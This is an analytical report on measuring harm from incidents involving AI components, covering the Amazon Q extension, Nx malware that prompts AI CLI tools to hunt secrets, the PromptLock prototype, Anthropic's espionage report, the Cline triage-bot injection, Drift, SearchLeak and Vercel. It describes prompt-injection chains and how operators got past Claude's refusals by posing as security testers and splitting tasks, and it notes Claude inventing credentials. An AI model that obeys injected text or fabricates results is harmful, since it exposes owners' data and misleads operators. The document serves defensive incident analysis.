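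The AI step might have helped disguise the attack. Visual Studio Code's marketplace scans each new version of an extension for malware and runs it in an isolated environment to see how it behaves. A request in plain English might get past those checks more easily than code that deletes files. None of the published accounts measures this, so an analyst should list it as a possible gain without a figure.

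AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an access token with overly broad permissions. The hacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in a release. AWS found that the code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on their systems. The hacker told 404 Media that the wiper code was defective on purpose, as a warning, which is compatible with AWS's account, though only the hacker knows whether the error was deliberate.

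A syntax error in the attacker's code prevented the damage, but OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, credits "safeguards". The difference matters because a safeguard might also stop the next attacker, while one attacker's syntax error gives no protection against a more careful one.

Early coverage exaggerated the AI's part in the attack, while AWS's first statement played down the stolen ability to publish code. In that statement, on the evening of July 23, AWS referred to a code change that someone had "attempted", but it acknowledged in a bulletin, last updated two days later, that the malicious code went out with the release. The hacker had reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit its poor security, and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, judged that it did not.

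CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, gives the inert code a CVSS score of 4.0, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. If the code had worked and an analyst had rated integrity and availability high, the score would have been 7.7. Ordinary deletion code in the same extension would also have scored 7.7, because CVSS rates the effect on the files regardless of what deletes them.

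A 2026 report about Amazon Q made a similar error. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software that supports Amazon Q in several code editors. If a user opened a project prepared by an attacker, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. AWS said the user first had to trust the project when prompted. Three days later, OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026) described the same commands as running "without user consent".

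The baseline should include the access an attacker already gets from the user's trust. In Visual Studio Code, trusting a project can allow the editor and its extensions to run the project's code without asking each time, so the attacker may already have other ways to run commands. The flaw would matter most for users who trusted a project but would not otherwise have run anything in it. AWS still classed the flaw as a failure to enforce a trust boundary, which seems right because, as in the LayerX dispute, a user who agrees to one thing hasn't agreed to everything an outsider might add.

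But the AI model seems to have played no part in this flaw. According to AWS's description, a supporting program runs the commands, and the attacker doesn't have to manipulate a model. The same flaw in an extension without AI would give an attacker the same access, so an analyst who classified it as AI harm would be relying on the product's name.

### Nx and the search for secrets

In the Amazon Q case, the AI step never ran. A month later, an attack on programmers who used Nx, a popular tool for building software, provided unusually good data on how well such a step works.

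On August 26, 2025, an attacker who had stolen a publishing token released malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for just over five hours. The malware collected access tokens and other secrets from programmers' machines and posted them in public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. It also looked for AI command-line interface (CLI) tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and asked any it found to list files that might be worth stealing. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, called it the first documented case of malware "weaponizing AI CLI tools".

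The malware was already running with the programmer's permissions, so the AI tools couldn't open anything for it that it couldn't open itself. They could at most help it find valuable files. Two security companies, Wiz and GitGuardian, examined the leaked data to see how often that happened. Their samples differ, as do some of their results:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
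| Success of the AI step | Stole data in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems wrote the requested list (26%) |
| Secrets leaked in the first wave | More than 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Private repositories exposed in the second wave | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* explains where the AI step failed. Some tools had no working account or credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and the attacker's claim that the search was authorized security testing led to refusals. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Google's Gemini failed because, by default, the tool could look only in its working folder. In many other cases, the AI searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. GitGuardian (2025) suggests that the refusals may have worked as an unintended security control.

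Even when the AI step worked, it found little. Wiz counted fewer than 100 valid secrets in about 20,000 stolen files and more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak, so the AI's share was below 5%. Attackers did much more damage with the GitHub tokens, which the malware took directly. In the second wave, they used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public, and GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 were valid.

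Even a share below 5% overstates the uplift, because the attacker could have searched for the same files without AI. The earliest instruction mostly listed places to look and file names to match, which an ordinary search program can handle. Neither company tested the two methods side by side, but GitGuardian's figures allow a rough comparison. The AI produced a list on 95 of 1,079 compromised systems, or about 9%, while an ordinary search could have run on all of them. To find as many secrets in total, the AI would have had to average more than eleven times as many per successful system as an ordinary search would per system.

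An AI search could have advantages that these figures don't capture. A model might recognize a valuable file whose name doesn't reveal its contents, and Wiz suggests that AI tools offer flexibility and may avoid detection. Wiz also points out that the method has more preconditions and so more ways to fail. On the evidence from Nx, the attacker would probably have done better with an ordinary search.

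Some later accounts still give the agent too much credit. Docker, which makes tools for packaging software, attributes the agent's role to its skill at searching and the lack of obstacles. Docker is right that the attack involved no gain in privileges, but Wiz's figures contradict both parts of that explanation. The agent usually failed, and refusals and folder restrictions stopped it in many cases.

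### PromptLock and the university prototype

On August 27, 2025, the day after the Nx attack began, the security company ESET announced a program it named PromptLock and called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Most ransomware carries its own attack code, but PromptLock contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and ran the scripts the model wrote in response.

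ESET (2025) found the samples on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for malware. A week later, ESET added that researchers at New York University had contacted it about a prototype that closely resembled the samples. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* confirms that the university team wrote the code and uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and no criminal had used it.

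Much of the misunderstanding arose as others repeated ESET's announcement. ESET wrote from the start that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Even some of the articles correcting the story overstated what ESET had claimed. CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild", though it also reported the caveat, and iTnews wrote in *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* that ESET had taken it for working ransomware made by criminals. ESET stands by its claim that this was the first known AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible as a description of the code, but PromptLock shouldn't be counted as an attack.

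The prototype also starts with substantial access. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is already running the program on the victim's machine with an ordinary user's permissions. It leaves out how the attacker gets in, gains higher privileges, avoids security software or spreads to other machines. An attacker with the same access could run conventional ransomware.

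In their tests on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, the models flagged 63% to 96% of the sensitive files. On a simulated company server, the larger of two OpenAI models found nine of ten sensitive files, and the program encrypted all nine. The model refused a request to read out the files' contents, so the ransom note was not personalized. The smaller model, the one in ESET's samples, produced encryption code that worked in eight runs, but the encryption was correct in only one of them. The attacker could have corrected for most of the errors when unlocking the files, but in rare cases an error could make the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable.

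Raz and colleagues argue that AI makes ransomware much cheaper. A complete run cost about $0.70 at commercial prices, whereas traditional campaigns needed teams and custom software. But a criminal with few skills may not need to hire a team, because gangs already lease their software for a subscription or a share of the profits, as Raz and colleagues describe in their history of ransomware. That lease is the better baseline for an amateur. The $0.70 also doesn't cover getting into the victim's computer, which is necessary under either arrangement.

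The prototype could still help an attacker. It writes different code each time, which makes it harder for security software to recognize, and it can mention a victim's own files in a ransom note. These features could make the attack more likely to succeed or the victim more likely to pay. But they wouldn't count toward the harm from a hijack, because the researchers used a model that anyone can download and run. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) sensibly treats the prototype as a hazard that had caused no harm.

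### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The company confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

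Two errors made the campaign look bigger than it was. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organizations, but that was the number it had targeted. Anthropic's summary first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

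The operators used accounts with Anthropic, so they didn't need to hijack another company's agent. They had to get around Claude's refusals, so they posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own. This deception was an alignment bypass, so the campaign doesn't measure ordinary access alone. But a real security tester could have asked for many of the same tasks, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of the work Claude would have done without the false story.

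The campaign sets a fairly high baseline for scoring a hijacked coding agent. An attacker who takes over a company's agent gains whatever that agent can reach inside the company. But if the attacker only wants help hacking somebody else, an account with the AI provider may be almost as useful until the provider closes it. Anthropic spent ten days investigating this campaign and banning accounts as it identified them, so an account obtained through deception can be useful for a while.

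#### The missing comparison

The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not the uplift it gave the attackers. A network scanner also does nearly all of its probing without human help, but that doesn't mean it causes 90% of an intrusion. The share also depends on what Anthropic counts as work. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Those minutes don't include building the framework that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part.

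Critics immediately noticed the missing baseline. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognize an attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done "with standard tooling".

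Anthropic's report partly supports the critics. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and its own software mostly connected those tools to Claude. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance claiming to have credentials that didn't work. The operators had to check the results, and a measure of uplift should subtract the time they lost on false ones.

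Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others, which answers part of Beaumont's complaint. He also estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That estimate at least provides a baseline, though Klein gave no calculation for it, and its significance depends on the attacker. A state agency with ten trained hackers to spare could assign them to other work, while a gang with one hacker might be able to run a campaign that it otherwise couldn't.

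Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people using standard tools would have broken into three of the 30 targets, and that one person using Claude broke into four. The uplift is one intrusion and the labor of nine people. If the ten people would also have broken into four, the uplift is only the labor of nine people. Claude could have done 85% of the tactical work in both cases.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned whether Claude was the group's best option. She thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it had access to private ones, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. Her explanation of the motive is speculative, but if the group had a suitable private model, Claude's uplift should be measured against that model as well as against standard tools. Chinese models in 2025 may have been less capable, in which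 case Claude still provided some uplift.

#### What stronger models change

Later results count against some of the early skeptics, who not only pointed out the missing comparison but also implied that AI could do little that ordinary tools couldn't. In the British and American government test of Kimi K3, the best closed models got most of the way through an attack on a simulated company network, and OpenAI's Astra model met the company's own threshold for critical cyber capability. Murray had warned in 2025, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, that even people who thought AI hacking was "lame" would be foolish to assume it would stay that way.

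The later results make Anthropic's general account more believable, because they show that models can carry out long sequences of hacking tasks. But the 2025 campaign used older models, so these results don't answer Easterly's question about it. The government test also compared AI models with one another, so it doesn't show what the attackers would have achieved with standard tools. Answering her question would require records of which tasks failed and how long people spent on them, or a trial in which similar teams attacked the same simulated network with and without Claude.

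Stronger models also improve what an attacker can do without a hijack. Even Kimi K3, an open model, once completed the whole simulated attack. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent in December 2026 just for hacking help therefore has better alternatives than one who did so in 2025. The hijack may add less of that help, though it still gives the attacker the agent's access to its owner's files.

### The errors that overstate

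If a report assumes the attacker would have achieved nothing without the AI, it credits the AI with work that other tools or people would have done anyway. Readers make this mistake when they treat 80 to 90% of the tactical work as 80 to 90% of the harm, or when they assume that the attacker would otherwise have missed every secret the AI tools found on an Nx user's machine. At the online shop, the same mistake would mean reporting the full $60,000 taken through the hijacked agent as added harm, although fraudsters could have got $20,000 by telephone. A report can avoid the mistake by naming the attacker's best alternative and estimating what it would have yielded. If no estimate is possible, the report should describe the AI's share of the work without calling it added harm.

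Counting access that the attacker needed beforehand is a separate error, and it can inflate a score even if the analyst has considered every alternative tool. The Amazon Q hacker could already publish code, the Nx malware was already running on programmers' machines, and the PromptLock prototype assumes that its program is already running too. The analyst can catch this error quickly by asking Chen's question about what privileges the attacker has gained. This works best if the analyst writes down the attacker's starting access before reading what the AI did, since a vivid account of an agent searching someone's files can make the analyst forget that the malware could open those files itself.

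Treating a demonstration as an incident confuses what could happen with what did. A demonstration like PromptLock can provide evidence about how likely an attempt is to succeed under laboratory conditions, but not about how many criminals will try or how much they will take, and expected harm depends on all three. Exposure figures cause the same confusion after real breaches. The Amazon Q extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that total included people who had installed earlier versions, and according to AWS the malicious code changed nothing on any customer's system.

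## Incident reports that credited the AI component with too little

An exaggerated report soon attracts critics, as Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign did, but a report that treats a hijacked component as minor may face less scrutiny, because the worst damage can come weeks later and in someone else's system. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, comparing what the attacker could reach before and after the hijacking shows that the harm was greater than first judged.

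### Cline and the bot with few permissions

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as an editor extension or a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a bot built on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the bot could run commands while handling it. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an outsider could therefore use an issue to take control of the bot.

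The bot appeared to offer an attacker little. It could read the project's code, which was public anyway, and edit issues. The only secret it could reach directly was the key that paid for its use of Claude. But Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that the bot also shared a temporary file store with the process that publishes nightly test versions of Cline. Someone who controlled the bot could use that store to get the publishing credentials. The nightly credentials could also publish the regular versions, so having separate processes for the two gave no protection.

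| | Outsider's access before | Outsider's access after |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's source code | Read | Read |
| Issues on the project's page | Post | Post and edit |
| The bot's Claude key | None | Use at Cline's expense |
| File store shared with the release process | None | Write |
| Cline's command-line program | Install | Publish new versions, until February 17 |
| Cline's editor extensions | Install | Potentially publish new versions, until Cline replaced the credentials |
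| Computers of people who install a tampered release | None | Run programs with the user's permissions |

An analyst who scored only the first three rows of the table might rate the losses of confidentiality and integrity as low, which gives a CVSS score of 6.5. Scoring every row gives 9.6, even if the analyst treats a user's decision to install the release as required interaction. Both scores are based on the same bot permissions.

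Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach Cline, once by messaging its chief executive, but nobody dealt with the report. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced an attack on the bot to January 28, almost four weeks after Khan's first report and 12 days before he went public. The intruder had apparently found a publicly visible copy of the project that Khan had used for testing. Khan's testing may therefore have helped the intruder, but a prompt response from Cline would have closed the route in time.

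Cline's replies after the disclosure also underestimated the problem. On February 10, the company told Khan that its approval rules for production releases had "helped reduce exposure", but a thief with the publishing credentials could ignore those rules. The same day, an anonymous sender told Khan they had Cline credentials that still worked, and Khan told Cline. Cline answered on February 11 that it had replaced every credential, that an audit had found no unauthorized releases, and that users didn't need to do anything. On February 17, somebody used one of the old credentials to publish a new version of the command-line program. Cline had deleted the wrong credential, and the page it used to check its work didn't list the exposed one.

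The unauthorized version of Cline also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on users' computers. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes after publication, but it stayed available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) gives StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. That count measures the damage better than the five million installations Cline has announced for its editor extensions, because the intruder didn't alter the extensions.

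The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the incident's severity "low", and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also considers the overall impact low. Bargury objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". The low rating is reasonable for users, who had to remove one unwanted program. But it understates the access the hijacked bot gave the intruder, who could have put almost anything in the release. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point, but the next one may intend real harm.

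An outsider had other ways to get code into Cline, such as submitting a malicious change and hoping reviewers missed it, or tricking a maintainer into giving up a password. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best of these worked 2% of the time and hijacking the bot worked 50%. The bot would then account for 48 of the 50 percentage points, even though it had the fewest permissions of any part of the system.

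### Salesloft Drift and the credentials behind a chatbot

The intruder at Cline manipulated a model to reach a credential, whereas the attacker in the Salesloft Drift breach seems to have taken the credentials without interacting with a model.

Drift, which Salesloft bought in 2024, is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Companies typically connect it to their customer records with Salesforce, a large provider of sales software. For each connection, Drift held a token, a string of characters that lets one program act inside another without a password. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of these records between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

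| | Attacker's access before | Attacker's access after |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records in Salesforce | None | Large exports from many companies |
| Mailboxes connected to Drift | None | A very small number of Google accounts |
| Other mailboxes at the same companies | None | None |
| Passwords and keys inside the stolen records | None | Whatever people had written there |
| Systems those passwords and keys open | None | Possible, depending on how soon the owners replaced them |

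The first public estimate of the damage was too small. On August 26, Larsen and colleagues passed on Salesloft's view that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9, and it advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. The early estimate was based on where investigators had seen damage, but a list of the tokens Drift held would have shown the wider risk immediately.

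Larsen and colleagues judged that the attacker mostly wanted credentials rather than the records themselves, and saw them search the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its own stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens. Some of the harm could therefore have fallen on Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all. CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* reports that it also advised customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

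#### Harm through the model and harm through its credentials

Salesloft later said that the campaign didn't result from a weakness in Drift. According to SecurityWeek (2025), the attacker was in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. That explains how the break-in happened, but it doesn't make Drift's part in the harm minor.

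An analyst should separately record the harm the attacker did through the model, by influencing the chat agent, and through stored credentials, by using the tokens. The published accounts describe no harm through the model, and all of the known damage came from the tokens. Both amounts belong in the component's score because an AI component includes the tools and credentials it can use. Companies gave Drift those tokens so that it could work with their customer records. If they score only the model, they will conclude that connecting a chat agent to their records is safe as long as nobody can trick it.

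Reporting the total as harm done by AI would be just as misleading. A sales tool without a language model could have held the same tokens and exposed the same records, so the breach provides little evidence about the dangers of language models. The same is true of the Amazon Q flaw, which involved only a supporting program. A company deciding what to connect to its chat agent needs the total, but a researcher studying how much models help criminals needs only the harm done through the model, which was zero in this breach.

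Stolen credentials can also give an attacker more power than control of the model would. The online shop's agent refuses to refund more than $200. If the agent's own software enforces that limit, a person who hijacks the agent through chat can't get past it, but a thief with the agent's payment key can send the payment company a $5,000 refund request. If the payment company enforces the limit, it stops both attackers. The agent behaves the same way in either case, so the shop has to check where the limit is enforced.

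### SearchLeak and three flaws that needed one another

SearchLeak was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search for businesses. Unlike Drift's tokens, which were dangerous on their own, no single flaw in the chain would have given an outsider any of a user's data. Researchers at the security firm Varonis found the chain, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time they published. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) concedes that each flaw "might seem manageable" on its own.

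The instruction flaw let an outsider's link tell Copilot what to do when a user clicked it. The filter flaw let part of Copilot's answer take effect before Microsoft's software had made it harmless. The exit flaw let data leave through a Microsoft service that Copilot's page trusted. Before the attack, the outsider could only send the user a link. What they could do afterwards depended on how many of the flaws were present:

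| Flaws present | What happens after the click | What the outsider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction flaw only | Copilot searches the user's data and shows the user the result | None of the user's data |
| Filter flaw only | The outsider has no say in Copilot's answer | None of the user's data |
| Exit flaw only | The outsider has no way to put the user's data on the exit route | None of the user's data |
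| Any two | The missing flaw still blocks the attack | None of the user's data |
| All three | Copilot finds data and the data leaves the company | Email, calendar entries or files that the user could open |

The outsider could not access any files that were closed to the user. Copilot acted as a confused deputy, as it had in EchoLeak, and anyone who used the user's permissions as the baseline would have calculated that the outsider gained nothing.

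#### Dividing the harm among the flaws

Let *H* be the expected harm from the whole chain. An analyst who scores each flaw as if the other two didn't exist gives each a zero, for a total of zero. One who scores each flaw by how much harm repairing it would prevent, with the other two still in place, gives each *H*, for a total of 3*H*. The correct total is *H*, which the analyst can find only by comparing the outsider's access before the click with their access after the data has left.

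This is the reverse of the shop's two refund agents, where repairing either agent alone saved nothing. If each flaw needs its own figure, Shapley values can again divide the total. In any order, the flaw counted last completes the chain and is credited with all of *H*. Each flaw comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is *H*/3.

For repairs, the shares matter less than how hard each flaw is to fix, because fixing the easiest one stops this chain. But the remaining flaws may become part of another chain. Varonis had already used the instruction flaw in Reprompt, its earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it also worked in the business version. A team that had treated the flaw as worthless once Reprompt's other parts were gone would have left a third of SearchLeak in place.

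#### Applying the CVSS rule for chains

FIRST's rule for chains combines the easiest route in with the most serious impact. It is guidance and not a formal part of CVSS. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also has a section on chaining. SearchLeak is a useful test because a careless analyst can get both the route in and the impact wrong.

The ease-of-attack score for a chain of flaws can't combine the easiest value for each metric from different flaws. In FIRST's worked example, the first flaw needs a user's help and the second doesn't, but the chain still needs that help because the attacker can't reach the second flaw without it. SearchLeak also begins with a click, so its score has to include user interaction.

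The impact takes more care, because the analyst should score each flaw for an attacker who already has whatever the earlier flaws provide. For an outsider, none of the three flaws discloses anything on its own. The worst lets the outsider influence what a user sees, which might count as a low loss of integrity, so taking the highest separate impact would give the chain a score of only 4.3. That method works in FIRST's example because the later flaw already has a high impact for somebody with an account on the machine, and the entry flaw gives the attacker that access. Here, an outsider who has exploited the instruction and filter flaws can use the exit flaw to take the user's data. The confidentiality impact is then high, and the chain scores 6.5.

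Microsoft's record of the flaw has the same score and vector. The US National Vulnerability Database gives 7.5 because its vector leaves out the click, which is hard to reconcile with Varonis's account. Microsoft also rates the flaw critical on its own severity scale. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the numerical scores are lower than that label and differ from each other. A company that repairs only flaws scored above 7.0 would have repaired this one if it used the database's score, but not if it used Microsoft's.

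Even a correct chain score can leave out what an attacker could do with the stolen data. Varonis notes that email subject lines often contain security codes, which could let an attacker into the user's other accounts. An analyst who was confident that the attacker could use those codes might rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high and get 8.8. Microsoft gave the same score in August 2026 to CoSnitch, which the United Nations University describes as a one-click chain that took data from the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft classifies both chains as information disclosure, but doesn't explain in its record why it rated integrity and availability high for CoSnitch and recorded no impact on either for SearchLeak. The 2.3-point difference between the two chains may come from the scoring as much as from the flaws.

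SearchLeak's uplift is smaller than its privilege delta, because an outsider who can get somebody to click a link can also send them to a fake login page. But SearchLeak's link led to a genuine Microsoft address, and the user didn't have to type a password. Suppose 100 employees click, and a fake page would have got passwords from ten of them. SearchLeak could have taken data from all 100, so its uplift is 90 employees. A stolen password might yield more data per person, so the analyst would also have to compare how much data each method takes.

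### Vercel and its employee's AI tool

All the SearchLeak flaws were in Microsoft's products, so one company could check the whole chain. But in April 2026, an attack on one company's AI tool reached the accounts of another company's customers.

Vercel hosts web applications and sells tools for building them. One of its employees used Context.ai, which SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) describes as a cloud platform that automates business tasks with AI. Vercel (2026) published an account of the incident on April 19 and added to it as its investigation continued. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, traces the start to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February. The attacker began with no access to any of these systems and gained it in stages:

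1. At Context.ai, the attacker obtained tokens for its customers' Google accounts.
2. This led to the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
3. The Google account gave the attacker the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there, the attacker reached some of Vercel's internal systems.
5. Those systems held customers' environment variables, the settings an application reads when it runs. The attacker decrypted some that customers had not marked as sensitive.

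The attacker did not alter the software packages Vercel publishes, which the company checked with GitHub, Microsoft and others.

The label "non-sensitive" made the loss sound smaller than it was. In Vercel's system, it meant only that the owner hadn't switched on extra protection for a variable. Vercel told customers that these variables could include database credentials and signing keys, and that deleting a project would not remove the danger because its secrets might still give access to live systems. An analyst who scored the loss by its label would have missed all of that access. Vercel initially identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also found other compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident, and these are rightly left out of the total.

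Vercel calls Context.ai a small tool, but estimates that the compromise of its Google connection could have affected hundreds of users at many organizations. For a supplier like this, most of the expected harm may fall on its customers:

expected harm = supplier's own loss + sum over customers of (chance that the attacker gets in × loss if they do)

Suppose a supplier would lose $100,000 itself and has 300 customers. If an attacker with the supplier's tokens has a 2% chance of getting into each customer's systems, at an average loss of $500,000, the customers' expected loss is $3 million. Scoring only the supplier's own data would capture about 3% of the $3.1 million total. Including the customers also raises the baseline, since the attacker could have sent them scam emails. If those emails worked 0.5% of the time, with the same average loss, they would cost the customers $750,000, leaving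 an uplift of $2.35 million.

Those chances depend on the attacker. Vercel judged this attacker highly sophisticated because they moved quickly and knew its products well. A less skilled attacker might have stopped after reading the employee's email.

Neither Vercel nor Trend Micro describes any manipulation of Context.ai's models, so this harm came through stored credentials, as it did with Drift. An AI tool that automates work across a company needs access to many of the company's systems, which may make its credentials more valuable than an ordinary program's, though one incident isn't enough to show how much more.

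### The errors that understate

Investigators can easily use the user's rights as the baseline because the logs record the attacker's actions under a legitimate account or connection, as they did with the shop's email assistant. In SearchLeak, the searches ran under the user's identity. At Vercel, part of the attack ran through an employee's account, and the Drift thefts appeared under the chat agent's own connection, which Google told companies to review. An investigator who checks only whether an account exceeded its permissions will find nothing wrong.

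The description of Cline's bot looked harmless because it listed the bot's direct permissions but not what they led to. To avoid this, an analyst can list everything the component can write and who reads or runs it, then every secret it can reach and what that secret opens, and repeat both steps for each new system. Weighting each loss by the probability that an attacker reaches it keeps this method from making every component look catastrophic, since nearly all of a company's systems connect eventually. A $1 million loss three steps away adds $125,000 if each step works half the time, but $125 if each step works one time in 20. Leaving the steps out would add zero in both cases.

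Scoring flaws one at a time misses harm that arises only when they are combined, as in SearchLeak. It can also make a repair look more complete than it is. The unauthorized Cline release depended on an open bot, a shared file store and a credential that stayed valid. On February 9, Cline removed the bot and stopped its release process from using the store, which blocked new attackers but not an intruder who already had the credential. Removing any one necessary condition prevents the harm if it is done before an attack, but once an attack is under way, the owner has to remove something the attacker still needs.

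"No evidence of exploitation" is informative only if exploitation would have left evidence that somebody looked for. If *p* is the chance of exploitation before the search, and *d* is the chance that the search would detect it, then after an empty search:

remaining chance of exploitation = *p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

Suppose *p* is 20%. A search that catches nine cases in ten lowers it to 2.4%, but one that catches one in ten lowers it only to about 18%. Cline's audit compared published releases with the project's records, so it was good at finding unauthorized releases. It could not detect a stolen credential that nobody had used yet, so *d* was close to zero for those. There was other evidence of stolen credentials, because Khan had pointed out suspicious failures in the nightly release process and the anonymous sender had claimed to hold working credentials.

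Microsoft recorded no exploitation of SearchLeak, but Varonis considers such attacks extremely hard for security teams to detect. Microsoft may have been able to see more on its own servers than its customers could, though its record doesn't describe what it checked. Cloudflare found no misuse of its 104 tokens but replaced them anyway, which was a sensible way to handle the same uncertainty.
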